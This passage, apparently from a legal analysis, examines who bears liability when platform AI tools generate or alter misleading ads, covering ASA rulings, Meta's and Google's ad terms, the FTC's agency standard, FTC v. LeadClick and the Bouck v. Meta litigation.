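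In the companion ruling on UKVAPINGSTORE, the seller did not reply, but the aggregator, Falcon Galaxy, cooperated. The ad displayed the shop's name and offers such as "Buy 3 Get 1 FREE", which also appeared on the page it linked to. Without the seller's account, the ASA wrote only that Falcon Galaxy "may have" created the ad without the seller's input. Despite this uncertainty, and although Falcon Galaxy had already removed the ad, the ASA gave both companies the same instruction as in the Golden Vape case.

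Some details of the Golden Vape case differ in RPC's *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen* (2025). The law firm dates the ad to February 2024 and gives the advertised product as "Elf Bar 4-in-1 Pods". The ASA's text has the November date, and it quotes the Elf Bar name from the page behind the ad, not from the ad itself. RPC also describes the ad as auto-generated, whereas the ASA wrote only that Shoparade created it. An aggregator that handles large numbers of listings presumably uses software for the work, but the ruling is not about AI. (Nor should it be confused with a ruling of February 2026, in which the ASA (2026) upheld a case over multi-buy offers in seven of Golden Vape's own eBay listings.)

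If a seller is responsible for an ad that a stranger made without its knowledge, a business that chose the AI tool, supplied the website and paid for the campaign has a much weaker excuse. If the imaginary seller of joint capsules advertised in Britain, it would be responsible under the Code for "clinically proven" even though nobody at the company had read that version of the ad.

*ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a later case, in which the ad for the betting company Midnite was made by an affiliate, a third party that promotes a company's products for commission. The affiliate argued that the young-looking man in the ad was not real and so had no age. The ASA was concerned with how he came across, and referred to his "casual and youthful presentation". An ad can therefore break the rule on how old someone in a gambling ad must look, even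 if that person is AI-generated.

### Whether the rule is fair

The vape rulings are hard on the sellers. Golden Vape could not have avoided the breach by writing its listing more carefully, because the law bans paid online ads for these products whatever the wording. It could not opt out of eBay's arrangement or find out through eBay when a partner used it. It could be sure of complying only by no longer selling the products on eBay. eBay had paid the aggregators and required sellers to consent to the arrangement, and Google had been paid to display the ads, but the ASA made no finding against either company.

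DWF's *ASA rulings round up 23 October 2024* (2024) describes a supermarket that, like Golden Vape, complained of a lack of control. An influencer had linked to its page for infant formula, another product that the law forbids advertising to the public. The supermarket said it could not block affiliates from generating links to products on its website, but the ASA still ruled against it. However, the supermarket paid affiliates for sales and had set up or joined the scheme to get such links, whereas Golden Vape wanted only an eBay listing.

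The ASA replied to the objection only briefly. It welcomed Golden Vape's attempt to have the ads removed and, in the other case, accepted that UKVAPINGSTORE might not have intended to promote its products this way. Osborne Clarke's *Vape escape ASA cracks down on vape ads* likewise notes that the ASA acknowledged that the sellers had not authorised the ads or had any input into them. The ASA then repeated that marketers must ensure their ads comply. That doesn't explain why an ad that a seller neither ordered nor knew about counts as the seller's own, which was the point in dispute.

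There are better reasons for holding the seller responsible. A first ASA ruling is mainly an instruction to stop, so blame matters less than it would if the ASA were punishing the seller. The seller receives the money from the sale, and it can press eBay to change its terms or sell its goods elsewhere. If responsibility depended on who made the ad, a business could leave its worst claims to affiliates and deny knowing about them. The party that made the ad may also be out of reach, as Shoparade was in practice when it ignored the ASA.

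These reasons justify a strict rule with mild consequences, but not large fines. The 2024 Act draws a similar distinction, since it makes many misleading practices criminal offences but generally lets a business defend itself by proving that the breach was due to another person or a cause beyond its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions. Golden Vape would have had a respectable argument under such a test. The CMA's guidance on AI agents concerns systems that a business uses or buys in, and Golden Vape had done neither. The vape rulings therefore don't show that the CMA could fine a seller for a stranger's ad.

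The objection is much weaker when the advertiser chose the tool. Phlo could have stopped using Dynamic Search Ads at any time, and by its own account it took down all its ads in that format. Superdry could have removed the word "sustainable". Neither had full control, but both knew that software would assemble their ads and accepted this in return for cheaper or better advertising. The objection is stronger for an advertiser whose platform switches on a generative feature without asking, and that advertiser's position is somewhere between Phlo's and Golden Vape's.

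### What the ASA asks of platforms

Rule 1.8 could in theory support findings against platforms, since a company that assembles a headline and sells the space for it is involved in "preparing or publishing" the ad. But the ASA gave Google no instruction in either Phlo or Superdry. It has dealt with platforms mostly through a separate voluntary scheme, the Intermediary and Platform Principles.

The ASA piloted the scheme from June 2022 to June 2023 with ten companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon Ads, TikTok, Snap and X. The six principles, set out in the ASA's *Intermediary and Platform Principles*, require fairly little of platforms. Platforms must tell advertisers that ads aimed at a UK audience have to follow the CAP Code, and must include this requirement in their policies and contracts. They must help publicise the ASA's work. For products such as alcohol, they must explain which tools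 advertisers can use to keep ads away from children and who is responsible for switching those tools on.

The first of the remaining two principles applies when an advertiser fails to amend or withdraw an ad after a ruling against it. The platform must act swiftly to remove the ad when CAP's Compliance team sends it a notice. It must do the same for an ad that indisputably breaks the Code on its face, even without a ruling. The second principle requires the platform to respond to reasonable requests for information that the ASA cannot get from the advertiser.

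The six principles do not require a platform to check an ad before showing it or to limit what its own software may write. They treat the platform as a carrier of other people's ads, which was more accurate in June 2022 than it is now. A platform has to remove an ad only after it has received a notice and the advertiser has failed to act, so the duty resembles secondary liability. The contract requirement also reinforces the advertiser's position as the responsible party. In the Phlo case, Google answered the ASA's questions and said the ad had come down once it knew of the investigation. That would satisfy the last two principles, but they would not have affected how the headline was created.

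The scheme was still unfinished well into 2026. RPC's *Online Advertising Taskforce* gave a target launch of summer 2026. In April, according to Lewis Silkin, Parker expected the ASA to finalise it later in the year, with a focus on social media companies and demand-side platforms, which buy ad space automatically for advertisers. There would be check-ins with companies that signed up and some form of public reporting, but the details were not settled. In June RPC noted that the ASA's annual report still did not set out the final obligations. The ASA appears not to have announced a launch by early December 2026, so the pilot's six principles remain the best available guide to what the scheme will ask of companies.

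The ASA also needs the platforms' money. Its funding model has hardly changed since 1974 and relies heavily on ad spending that passes through agencies, according to the ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce*. Small businesses that use Meta's or Google's tools often have no agency. Google and Meta have provided extra interim funding while a taskforce looks for a permanent solution. Two companies whose software writes ads are therefore helping to fund the body that decides how much responsibility to place on them, though there is no evidence that this has influenced any ruling.

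Binding duties for platforms are more likely to come from Ofcom, the communications regulator. In July 2026 it published a draft code under the Online Safety Act with nearly 40 measures against scam ads, such as banning the people behind them and stopping them from opening new accounts. Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026) reported that the code, once in force, would give large platforms their first legal duty to take robust measures against such ads. The duty would cover fraud, which requires dishonesty. An honest business whose ad tool adds "clinically proven" to a true description is not committing fraud, so the code would probably leave that ad to the ASA and the CMA.

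## REI and True Classic: images altered by the platform's own settings

Unlike Phlo and Superdry, the clothing brand True Classic and the outdoor retailer REI supplied finished pictures, and later found that Meta's software had replaced or altered them. Both companies objected that they had not approved the changes. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on either ad, so the facts come from the companies' statements and press reports.

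True Classic usually aims its ads at men aged 30 to 45. In 2025 its best-performing ad on Meta showed a young man in a matching fleece set. Meta replaced him with an AI-generated picture of a cheerful grandmother in an armchair, according to *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarizes reporting by Business Insider. The ad ran for several days, until customers told True Classic about it. Meta replied that advertisers who use its full image generation feature can review the pictures before an ad runs. Bryan Cano, True Classic's head of marketing, said he had not been able to preview this one. Both statements could be true if the picture came from a different feature. Previewing did work for the e-bike company Lectric, which caught a generated picture of a car flying through clouds before it ran.

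In June 2026, REI ran an Instagram ad for a bicycle by the French brand Van Rysel. The bicycle had a second pair of handlebars coming out of the saddle, a missing crank arm and disc brakes on the wrong side of the wheel. PPC Land (2026) reported that the picture was originally a real photograph from a Van Rysel shoot, and that the software changed both the bicycle and the model's face. Van Rysel confirmed that it had not made the altered version, TechSpot reported. REI removed the ad on 22 June, after about a week, and said that Meta had "auto-enrolled us in an AI personalization tool". Meta declined to comment, according to Shopifreaks' *REI gets roasted over an Instagram ad* (2026), so the only account of the enrolment is REI's. The Interline argued that probably nobody at REI or Van Rysel saw the picture before it ran, because Meta's system generated it on the fly.

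Both pictures are weak examples of misleading ads. Few buyers would believe that REI's bicycle had handlebars on its saddle. The image of the grandmother may have wasted True Classic's money without misrepresenting the clothes. The public noticed both errors because they were absurd. If the software had instead shown the bicycle with better brakes than it really has, the ad would have misled more people and probably run longer.

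A reported change to prices is closer to that case. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how Meta's tools took discounts from a shop's website and put them in its ads, even though the shop had turned promotions off on the ad it copied. If such a discount had expired or covered only some of the goods, the ad would misstate the price. In *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026), Ori Gold, who runs the agency Bench Media, mentioned similar errors, including a crop that hides a disclaimer and rewritten text that changes the meaning of an offer.

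### Settings that do not stay off

The switches for these features are in several places, and some apply only to a single ad. The switch for AI creative testing, in which Meta tries generated versions on a small share of ad views, is in the account-wide settings. The one for website discounts is in Commerce Manager, a separate tool. In the discount case, the shop had used the switch on the original ad, which did not control the copy.

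Many features are on unless the advertiser turns them off. Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing told Gray that Meta had also applied new features to ads built before those features existed. Other features are off by default, but EMARKETER's *Meta's AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* reports that advertisers have encountered bugs that turn them on. One executive said this had affected most of 15 clients. The agency Formada Social found that features turned back on when it duplicated an approved ad. Flat Circle, an agency that manages about $100 million of Meta advertising a year, sets aside several mornings a week to check that the features are still off. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* reports that a Meta representative offered to check one agency's ads by hand before a big launch, which suggests that Meta knew about the problem.

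Reporters were looking for unhappy advertisers, so these accounts don't show how common the fault is. But several agencies independently describe similar problems, and Meta has not published figures that would contradict them. In Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said that advertisers can opt out of testing at any time and "are always in control of their experience", but would not discuss particular cases on the record. The clothing brand Snag Tights noticed generated changes to its ads in summer 2025 and asked Meta to turn off testing for its account, which Meta did.

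Meta told Business Insider that its terms make the advertiser responsible for reviewing what the AI produces. That is reasonable if the advertiser knows the AI has produced something to review.

### How the contracts divide the losses

While Meta's revised terms are paused, its older clause on AI tools presumably still applies. Under the wording Rijo quotes, advertisers "may choose to use" the tools and accept that the output may be misleading. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* also requires advertisers to preview generated material before publishing it. Meta gives no warranty that the material is accurate.

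Under the older wording, REI could argue that it did not "choose" to use the tool if Meta enrolled it without its knowledge. REI could also point out that courts tend to interpret unclear standard terms against the company that drafted them. Meta could answer that leaving a default on is a choice, or rely on its general rule that advertisers are responsible for their ads. The paused terms would have settled the matter in Meta's favour, because they cover features that Meta turns on itself and assign "any and all risks" to the advertiser.

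Google has already made a similar change. Its US terms from November 2021 described generative features as optional and made customers "solely responsible" for the results of using them. New terms took effect on 1 July 2026, and Google's notice to advertisers refers to a "continued obligation to review, approve, or remove" everything its features generate. According to a comparison by Google's own Gemini model, published in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Terms of Service Updated For AI Changes After 8 Years* (2026), the new terms drop the language about optional features and make advertisers responsible for whatever the features generate or modify. The notice is better evidence than Gemini's comparison, but Zazoun (2026), in *Google Ads' new Terms of Service*, also reads the new terms as formalising Google's right to generate ads while leaving customers responsible for reviewing them.

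Google's 2021 terms provided the service "as is" and did not promise to tell customers about defects. Customers had to indemnify Google, without limit, against third-party claims over their ads. The terms capped Google's liability to a customer at what the customer owed for the thirty days before the problem began. Google mentions no change to the indemnity in its notice, and the Gemini comparison indicates that the cap remains but now counts only spending on the account in dispute.

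Counting only what an advertiser spent before the problem began greatly limits what a new advertiser can recover. If the seller of joint capsules ran its $50-a-day campaign on Google, and "clinically proven" first appeared on the fourth day, the seller would have spent $150 by then and could recover no more than that from Google, however long the ad ran afterwards. That is probably too little to justify an individual arbitration, although the new terms reportedly allow small claims court and let 25 or more similar claims proceed in batches.

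Google's Australian terms of November 2023 were more generous. They set the cap at three months' spending or A$25,000, whichever was greater, and the indemnity did not cover losses caused directly by Google's own negligence or misconduct. Google introduced these terms on the day Australia began penalising unfair terms in standard contracts with small businesses, which probably explains the difference.

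Because none of these clauses binds a regulator or a customer, the platform's protection depends on whether the advertiser can pay. Suppose customers sue the capsule seller and Meta together, and a court orders Meta to pay them $200,000. (Whether a court could do so is the kind of question raised in Bouck.) Meta would have to pay the customers and then claim the money back from the seller under the indemnity. If the seller has only $30,000, Meta bears the remaining $170,000. The disclaimers may also help the customers, because a company that warns its clients about misleading output would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen it.

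### What a duty to review would require

Reading the 40 versions of the capsule ad might take half an hour and would give someone at the company a good chance of noticing "clinically proven". According to Meta's documentation, when an advertiser requests generated text through Meta's programming interface, the system pauses the new ad so that someone can read the suggestions before activating it. But Meta tells advertisers who find any suggestion unacceptable to make a new ad without text generation, so rejecting one version could mean giving up all the others.

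The work continues after the first 40 because Google's obligation is ongoing and its tools keep producing material. PPC Land (2026) put the output of two Google campaign types at nearly 70 million pieces in the last quarter of 2025, and noted that no human individually approves a large portion of the ads people see. Google's software also combines the pieces, so ten headlines, five descriptions and eight pictures make 400 possible ads. Someone who approved all 23 pieces would not have seen the combinations, and two pieces that are accurate separately can mislead together. For example, "Studied in clinical trials" is true of one ingredient, but beside a photograph of the bottle it becomes a claim about the capsules.

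When software writes a version for each viewer, removing a bad ad achieves little because only one person was going to see it. The seller can still restrict the tool and check samples. Social Media Today reported that Meta lets advertisers list words its text generator must leave out. The seller could exclude "clinically proven", but would also have to list similar phrases such as "doctor-tested" and "backed by science". The list doesn't apply to images, and in June 2026 PPC Land found no documented way to protect part of an image from alteration.

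An advertiser can't review a version of its ad that the preview omits. Cano says this happened to True Classic, and Meta's documentation describes a milder case. If a preview of a generated background isn't ready, the system shows a stock picture marked as pending, and a careful advertiser can wait and ask again. When a version never appears in the preview, a clause requiring review only determines who pays, because the advertiser can't comply with it. A court might not let the platform rely on that clause, since contract law generally excuses a party whose performance the other side prevented. That would help the advertiser against the platform but not against the FTC.

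### Who could prevent the error more cheaply

Lawyers who use economics often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, an idea associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. For "clinically proven", that is usually the seller, who knows that nobody has tested the capsules. Meta would have to request evidence for millions of products and employ people able to judge it. If the platform always paid, a dishonest seller could write a vague product page and let the tool exaggerate. David Halter of the agency Dentsu told Gray that "the brand and agency remain accountable" for what reaches the market.

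A person with no special knowledge could see that REI's bicycle was wrong. Meta's system had the original photograph and could have compared it with the altered one or prompted REI to approve the change. REI said it didn't know the tool was on. Unlike Golden Vape, REI had bought the ad, but that gave it no better chance to see the altered picture.

Meta is also much better placed than advertisers to fix the switches. If a million advertisers each spent ten minutes a week checking that features were still off, the checks would take about 167,000 hours a week, while Meta could repair the fault once. Brands told Business Insider that Google had largely avoided Meta's worst failures, although Google's Performance Max also crops and rewrites ads automatically. Business Insider spoke to only eight advertisers and agency executives, but their experience suggests that a platform's design affects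 how often such errors occur.

Meta can reply that the tools work and that constant approval requests would make them less useful. In Edge Marketing's month-long test, an ad with a generated background led to five purchases and the original led to none, but the generated version received twice the spending, and Harangi did not draw a broad conclusion from one test. Many small businesses would probably approve every request without reading it. These are good reasons to offer the features, but they don't justify charging an advertiser for the mistakes of a feature it had switched off.

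A fairer contract would make the advertiser pay for errors in any version it had approved or had a real opportunity to see, and make the platform pay for errors in changes it hadn't shown the advertiser. Gold's agency already does something similar by letting Meta choose which approved ad each person sees while people control what the ads say. The capsule seller would still be liable to the FTC for "clinically proven". But if Meta had added the phrase without showing it to the seller, the seller could recover its losses from Meta, including any refunds it owed customers, and the $1,050 cap would not apply.

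## LeadClick and the US rule on who is liable besides the advertiser

A contract that makes the advertiser pay for a platform's mistakes does not bind the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against other companies that played a large enough part in a deception. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how large that part must be in *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), a case about fake news sites that promoted diet products. LeadClick managed the network of marketers who wrote the sites, and the court held it liable although it had not written them itself.

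### How the FTC proves deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's test, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point. Besides false statements, the FTC's 1983 policy statement lists misleading prices and "bait and switch" offers, in which a seller advertises one product in order to sell another. Because an ad only has to be likely to mislead, the FTC doesn't have to find a customer who believed it. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent either.

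The FTC's advice to advertisers gives an example of an implied claim: an ad saying that a mouthwash "kills the germs that cause colds". A reasonable consumer could conclude from this that the mouthwash prevents colds, so the advertiser needs proof of that too, even though the ad never says it. An AI ad generator could therefore produce an unlawful ad even if every sentence in it is true.

Health claims usually require "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which means tests or studies that qualified people have reviewed and that use methods experts accept. Letters from satisfied customers are not normally enough, and a money-back guarantee does not replace the evidence. The imaginary seller of joint capsules also could not defend "clinically proven" by adding small print that contradicts it.

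The FTC concentrates its enforcement against deceptive ads on national campaigns, patterns of deception, and claims that could harm people's health or cost a lot of people money. A company that spends $50 a day on capsule ads might never attract its attention. A platform whose software added unsupported health claims to thousands of such campaigns would fit those criteria much better.

### What an advertising agency should have known

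The FTC has long held advertising agencies responsible along with their clients, but under a different standard. It looks at how far the agency participated in preparing the ad and whether it knew or should have known that the ad contained false or deceptive claims. Agencies must check the information behind a claim themselves and may not rely on the client's assurance. Because the standard covers what an agency should have known, a careless agency can be liable even if it honestly believed the ad.

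TBWA, an ad agency for the carmaker Nissan, produced a commercial in which a pickup truck appeared to push a dune buggy up a steep sand hill, but cables were pulling both vehicles. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the FTC alleged that TBWA was liable because it had produced the ad and knew or should have known that it was misleading. Nissan and TBWA settled, so no court ruled on the theory.

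In a later case, the agency Marketing Architects paid $2 million over radio ads for weight-loss products. The trade association 4A's, in *FTC Issues a $2 Million Reminder to Ad Agencies*, explains that the FTC argued the agency must have known the claims lacked evidence. One of the FTC's three grounds was a 2014 complaint about similar claims by another of the agency's clients, Sensa, which had to pay $26.5 million. On that reasoning, a platform that has seen regulators act against one joint supplement would have trouble arguing that it didn't know similar claims for another lacked evidence.

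The FTC advises catalogue sellers to stick to claims that someone can support and to avoid embellishing what the manufacturer says. This advice fits ad generators even more closely, since a model that turns "studied in clinical trials" into "clinically proven" has embellished the manufacturer's words. But the guidance is for human marketers, and a platform would argue that it sells ad space and software and has neither an agency's professional judgement nor its knowledge of the client.

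### LeadClick and the fake news sites

LeanSpa sold weight-loss and "colon cleanse" products online. In September 2010 it hired LeadClick, which ran a network of independent affiliates. LeanSpa typically paid LeadClick $35 to $45 each time an affiliate's ad led someone to enrol in a free trial. LeadClick passed 80% to 90% of this to the affiliate and kept the remaining $3.50 to $9.

Some affiliates built websites that looked like news sites. They carried photographs of supposed reporters, who claimed to have tested the products and found that they worked, and comments from invented consumers. An FTC investigator identified 24 affiliate sites from LeadClick's traffic records that had each sent at least 1,000 people through the network, and all 24 were fake news sites.

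On appeal, LeadClick didn't dispute that the sites were deceptive. It argued that only the affiliates were liable, because they had created the content. The court disagreed and held that a company is liable if it knows of the deception and either participates directly in it or has authority to control it. Courts had previously used this test to decide when an individual was liable for a corporation's deception. Under the test, a company that knows of the deception and has authority to control it is liable even if it takes no direct part.

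The FTC had strong evidence that LeadClick knew about its affiliates' deceptive sites. One LeadClick employee testified that "everyone was using 'em". Another had compiled a "scouting report" of possible affiliates for LeanSpa that listed only names like BreakingNewsat6.com. An account manager admitted seeing untrue information on affiliates' sites, including sites that advertised LeanSpa.

LeadClick's staff also participated by recruiting affiliates with fake news sites and suggesting edits. One employee told an affiliate to keep the picture of the reporter but "just add" the word "advertorial", and another advised that claiming a loss of 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks was "more realistic" than claiming a larger one. LeadClick also bought banner space on genuine news sites and resold it to affiliates, whose banners led readers to the fake sites.

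As for control, LeadClick's standard contract required affiliates to submit their pages for approval before using them. An employee had told one affiliate that "News Style landers are totally fine". The court concluded that LeadClick, as manager of the network, had a responsibility to ensure that its affiliates' ads were not deceptive.

LeadClick objected that this was in effect liability for aiding and abetting, which the FTC Act does not expressly provide for. The court left open whether the Act allows such liability and held LeadClick liable for its own conduct. In the terms used here, this is direct rather than secondary liability, although it still requires knowledge, but not intent to deceive.

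LexBlog's *online advertiser denied immunity under section 230 of the cda* (2015) reported that the trial court had ordered LeadClick to give up the entire $11.9 million it received from LeanSpa. The appeals court upheld the judgment. The order was harsh because LeadClick had probably lost money on the account. It had billed LeanSpa $22 million, of which the affiliates' usual share would have been $17.6 million to $19.8 million, and it paid affiliates before LeanSpa paid it.

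The appeals court reversed a second order, which required LeadClick's parent company, CoreLogic, to give up $4.1 million. CoreLogic had advanced about $13 million to cover LeadClick's bills and was entitled to repayment. The reversal probably made the main judgment harder to collect, because LeadClick had stopped operating in 2011 and still owed CoreLogic about $8 million.

### Why Section 230 did not protect LeadClick

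Section 230 protects a company from a claim if the company provides an interactive computer service, the claim is based on information from someone else, and the claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of that information. LeadClick argued that it met all three conditions. The service it cited was a server that invisibly routed customers to LeanSpa's website so that LeadClick could count them. The court doubted that Congress had meant to protect this kind of service but did not decide the question.

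The court decided the case on the other two conditions. It held that LeadClick had helped develop the deceptive content, and contributed materially to what made it unlawful, by recruiting and paying the affiliates and editing some of their pages. It also held that the FTC's claim concerned LeadClick's own deceptive acts, so the claim did not treat LeadClick as the publisher of someone else's words.

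Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends a broad reading of Section 230, feared in *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230?* that the ruling could create a "Section 230-free zone for consumer protection agencies". His fear is reasonable for the last ground, since a regulator can describe almost any decision to run an ad as the platform's own conduct. The finding about content is narrower because it depends on what LeadClick's employees did to the pages. That finding matters more for generated ads, where the dispute, as in Bouck, is over whether the model contributed what made the ad unlawful.

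### Applying the test to a platform that writes the ad

If the FTC brought a case against the platform whose model wrote "clinically proven" for the capsules, it could easily establish deception, for the same reasons as against the seller. The platform also participated more directly than LeadClick, which mostly edited and approved other people's pages. The platform's software wrote the false words, chose who saw them and spent more money on the version that sold.

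A LeadClick employee advised an affiliate to stop naming acai berry on its page and to write "secret" or "formula" instead, because LeadClick had "noticed a huge increase" in enrolments from pages that did not mention acai. The employee was choosing words by their results, much as AdLlama is trained to do, but an employee could be questioned about the suggestion later.

Authority to control is also easy to show. The platform can reject an ad, retrain the model or block it from making health claims. It owns the system that writes the ads, while LeadClick could only instruct its affiliates. The platform does not hold the seller's evidence, but LeadClick was liable even though it had not tested the diet pills.

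The analogy is weak on knowledge. LeadClick's employees had seen and discussed the fake sites, while nobody at the platform has read the capsule ad. Everyone there may know that language models invent things, and the platform's terms may even warn of it, but that matches only LeadClick's general knowledge that fake news sites were common in the industry. The FTC also proved that LeadClick knew its own affiliates were using such sites, so the court did not have to decide whether the general knowledge alone would have been enough.

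The proportion of false ads matters too. The vast majority of the traffic from LeadClick's network to LeanSpa came through fake news sites. In El and Zou's sales experiments, fewer than 4% of the pitches were misleading. A platform with a similar rate could argue that it runs a mostly honest service that makes mistakes, rather than a deceptive scheme. That argument would be weaker if the platform's own tests had shown that the model regularly invented trials for supplements, or if the platform kept running the capsule ad after a complaint.

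The FTC might do better in California, where Meta and Google have their headquarters, because LeadClick binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In the earlier case of FTC v. Neovi, the appeals court that covers California held a company liable for creating and delivering cheques for customers whose identity it had not properly verified. The company had reason to believe that a vast number of the cheques drew on accounts without authorisation. "Reason to believe" is easier to prove than actual knowledge. But Neovi concerned unfair practices, not deception, and a platform could again reply that its false ads are a small share of the total.

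The FTC could also try to avoid the knowledge requirement by treating the platform as the maker of the claim. The ordinary test for deception would then apply, and ignorance would be no defence. LeadClick's main defence was that it hadn't created the content, and a platform whose model wrote the ad can't easily argue that. One objection is that strict liability would treat the platform more severely than an advertising agency that did the same work. An agency's copywriter also creates the claim, but the FTC still asks whether the agency knew or should have known that it was false.

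The agency standard therefore seems the best fit for a platform that writes ads. It could make the platform liable in the capsule case. The platform had the seller's page, which mentioned trials of one ingredient, and comparing the page with the ad would have shown that the model had added "proven". A platform that trains its model on clicks can expect some false claims, so if it makes no such comparison, it arguably should have known that the ad was misleading. If the seller itself had falsely written "clinically proven" on the page, the comparison would not have caught the false claim. The platform could then be at fault only for failing to ask for evidence. Agencies have to ask for it, but doing so would be far more expensive across millions of advertisers.

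### What money the FTC can recover

The FTC can no longer use Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to obtain a payment order like the one against LeadClick. For decades, it had used that section to ask federal courts for refunds and the return of unlawful gains. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), a case about a payday lender, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) allows courts to issue injunctions but not to order such payments. The decision did not change LeadClick's test for who is liable.

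The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the Act, but for a breach of Section 5 alone this usually takes two steps. It must first obtain a final cease-and-desist order through its own administrative process, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The seller of the capsules is strictly liable for the deception, so the fact that nobody read the ad doesn't matter at the first step. It could matter a great deal at the second, because it is hard to call a company dishonest over a sentence it never saw, so automation can protect an advertiser from having to pay refunds.

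If a company breaks a specific FTC rule, the FTC can go directly to court for redress, and for civil penalties if it can prove the company had the required knowledge. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that engages in a practice it knows the FTC found unlawful in an earlier litigated case. To establish such knowledge, the FTC sent notices about unsupported claims in April 2023 to almost 700 companies that sell products such as supplements and over-the-counter medicines. A capsule seller that had received a notice would be more exposed to penalties than one that had not.

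A company that violates a cease-and-desist order risks a fine of $53,088 per day for each ad, according to a 2025 version of the FTC's advice. If the seller were already under an order and the software wrote "clinically proven" again, one ad that ran for three weeks could in theory cost the seller over $1.1 million. A court would probably impose much less on a business with four employees. Still, an advertiser under an order would be unwise to let a tool it can't check word its ads.

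States can still recover money where their own laws allow it, because AMG concerned only the federal Act. Connecticut and the FTC sued LeadClick together, and the appeals court applied the same analysis to the state's consumer protection statute.

### The FTC's position in 2025 and 2026

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has opposed special rules for AI while insisting that existing law applies to it in the same way as to anything else. In 2025 this mostly meant restraint, and by the end of that year the FTC had withdrawn its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. By September 2026 the emphasis had changed. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson told a Reuters event on 25 September that it was too early for new laws, and accused companies of trying to avoid liability by describing AI agents as if they were people. He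 argued that nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when a person uses one.

This makes it harder for a company to blame its software, but it doesn't settle which company is using the tool. The seller used the platform's generator to sell capsules, and the platform used it to earn money from the seller. Ferguson was speaking about autonomous agents, after several security incidents at AI companies, and did not address how two businesses should share responsibility for an ad.

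A recent FTC case about AI and advertising concerns a different problem. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. The FTC alleged that they had deceived customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service they advertised as AI-powered, but the firms settled, so the allegations remain unproven. In such cases, the advertiser sells the AI and exaggerates what it can do. These cases show that the FTC applies Section 5 to AI products as it does to other products, but they give no guidance on claims that an ad system adds to an ad for someone else's product.

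A proposed policy statement from July 2026 is slightly more relevant, because it concerns how companies shape what their models write. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported the FTC's warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the plan to the FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict television ads for sugary foods, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers. If shaping outputs to obey a state law can be deceptive, shaping them to win clicks presumably can be too. However, the proposal was aimed at state regulation, and reading it as a policy on advertising would be a stretch.

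The FTC's most direct move towards platforms concerns scams. On 24 September 2026, the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering updating its rule against impersonating governments and businesses to address the role of platforms. The existing rule targets the impostors themselves. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the FTC wrote in its notice that platforms make money by optimising other companies' ads whether or not those companies are honest. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the FTC's complaint that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

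The advocacy group Truth in Advertising supported new duties in a comment filed on 30 November. As evidence, its *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* describes searches for "passport application" and "passport renewal" in which Google's top sponsored result was Gov+, a private company. Google's policy is to label such ads "Not a government website", but this one had no label. The example suggests that a platform may not consistently apply even a simple rule of its own, and checking whether an advertiser is a government body is much easier than checking whether a capsule works.

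After this notice, the FTC would still have to publish a proposed rule before it could adopt a final one. A final rule would let it seek money from platforms in court without first going through its administrative process. But the rule would cover only impersonation, so an honest company's capsule ad would remain subject to Section 5 and the slower route to refunds.

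## Bouck and Suddeth: is Meta liable for ad text its model wrote?

People who sue a platform over somebody else's ad often lose because of Section 230. LeadClick lost that protection partly because its employees had edited deceptive pages. On 24 March 2026, Richard Seeborg, chief judge of the Northern District of California, considered whether a platform can also lose it because of what its software writes. He was ruling on two class actions against Meta over ads for penny-stock scams. He allowed Bouck v. Meta to continue because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated false text and images. He dismissed Suddeth v. Meta because the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta had spread ads made by other people. In June he dismissed Bouck as well, for a reason unrelated to Section 230. No court has found that Meta's tools wrote any of the ads.

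### Two similar scams, two different complaints

The Bouck plaintiffs sued in June 2025, according to Law360, after losing money on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings (CLEU). According to the allegations Seeborg summarises in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), scammers bought Facebook and Instagram ads in which well-known people appeared to endorse investment groups. One ad showed Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, and promised a stock strategy that could return 30% to 40% a day.

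People who clicked ended up in WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers urged them to buy CLEU. The advisers predicted gains of up to 380% within a month and offered to cover up to 80% of any losses. The share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days. The scammers' partners had secretly acquired 240 million shares and were selling them to the victims. When the market learned of this on 30 January 2025, the price fell to 15 cents. The plaintiffs put their losses at more than $300 million.

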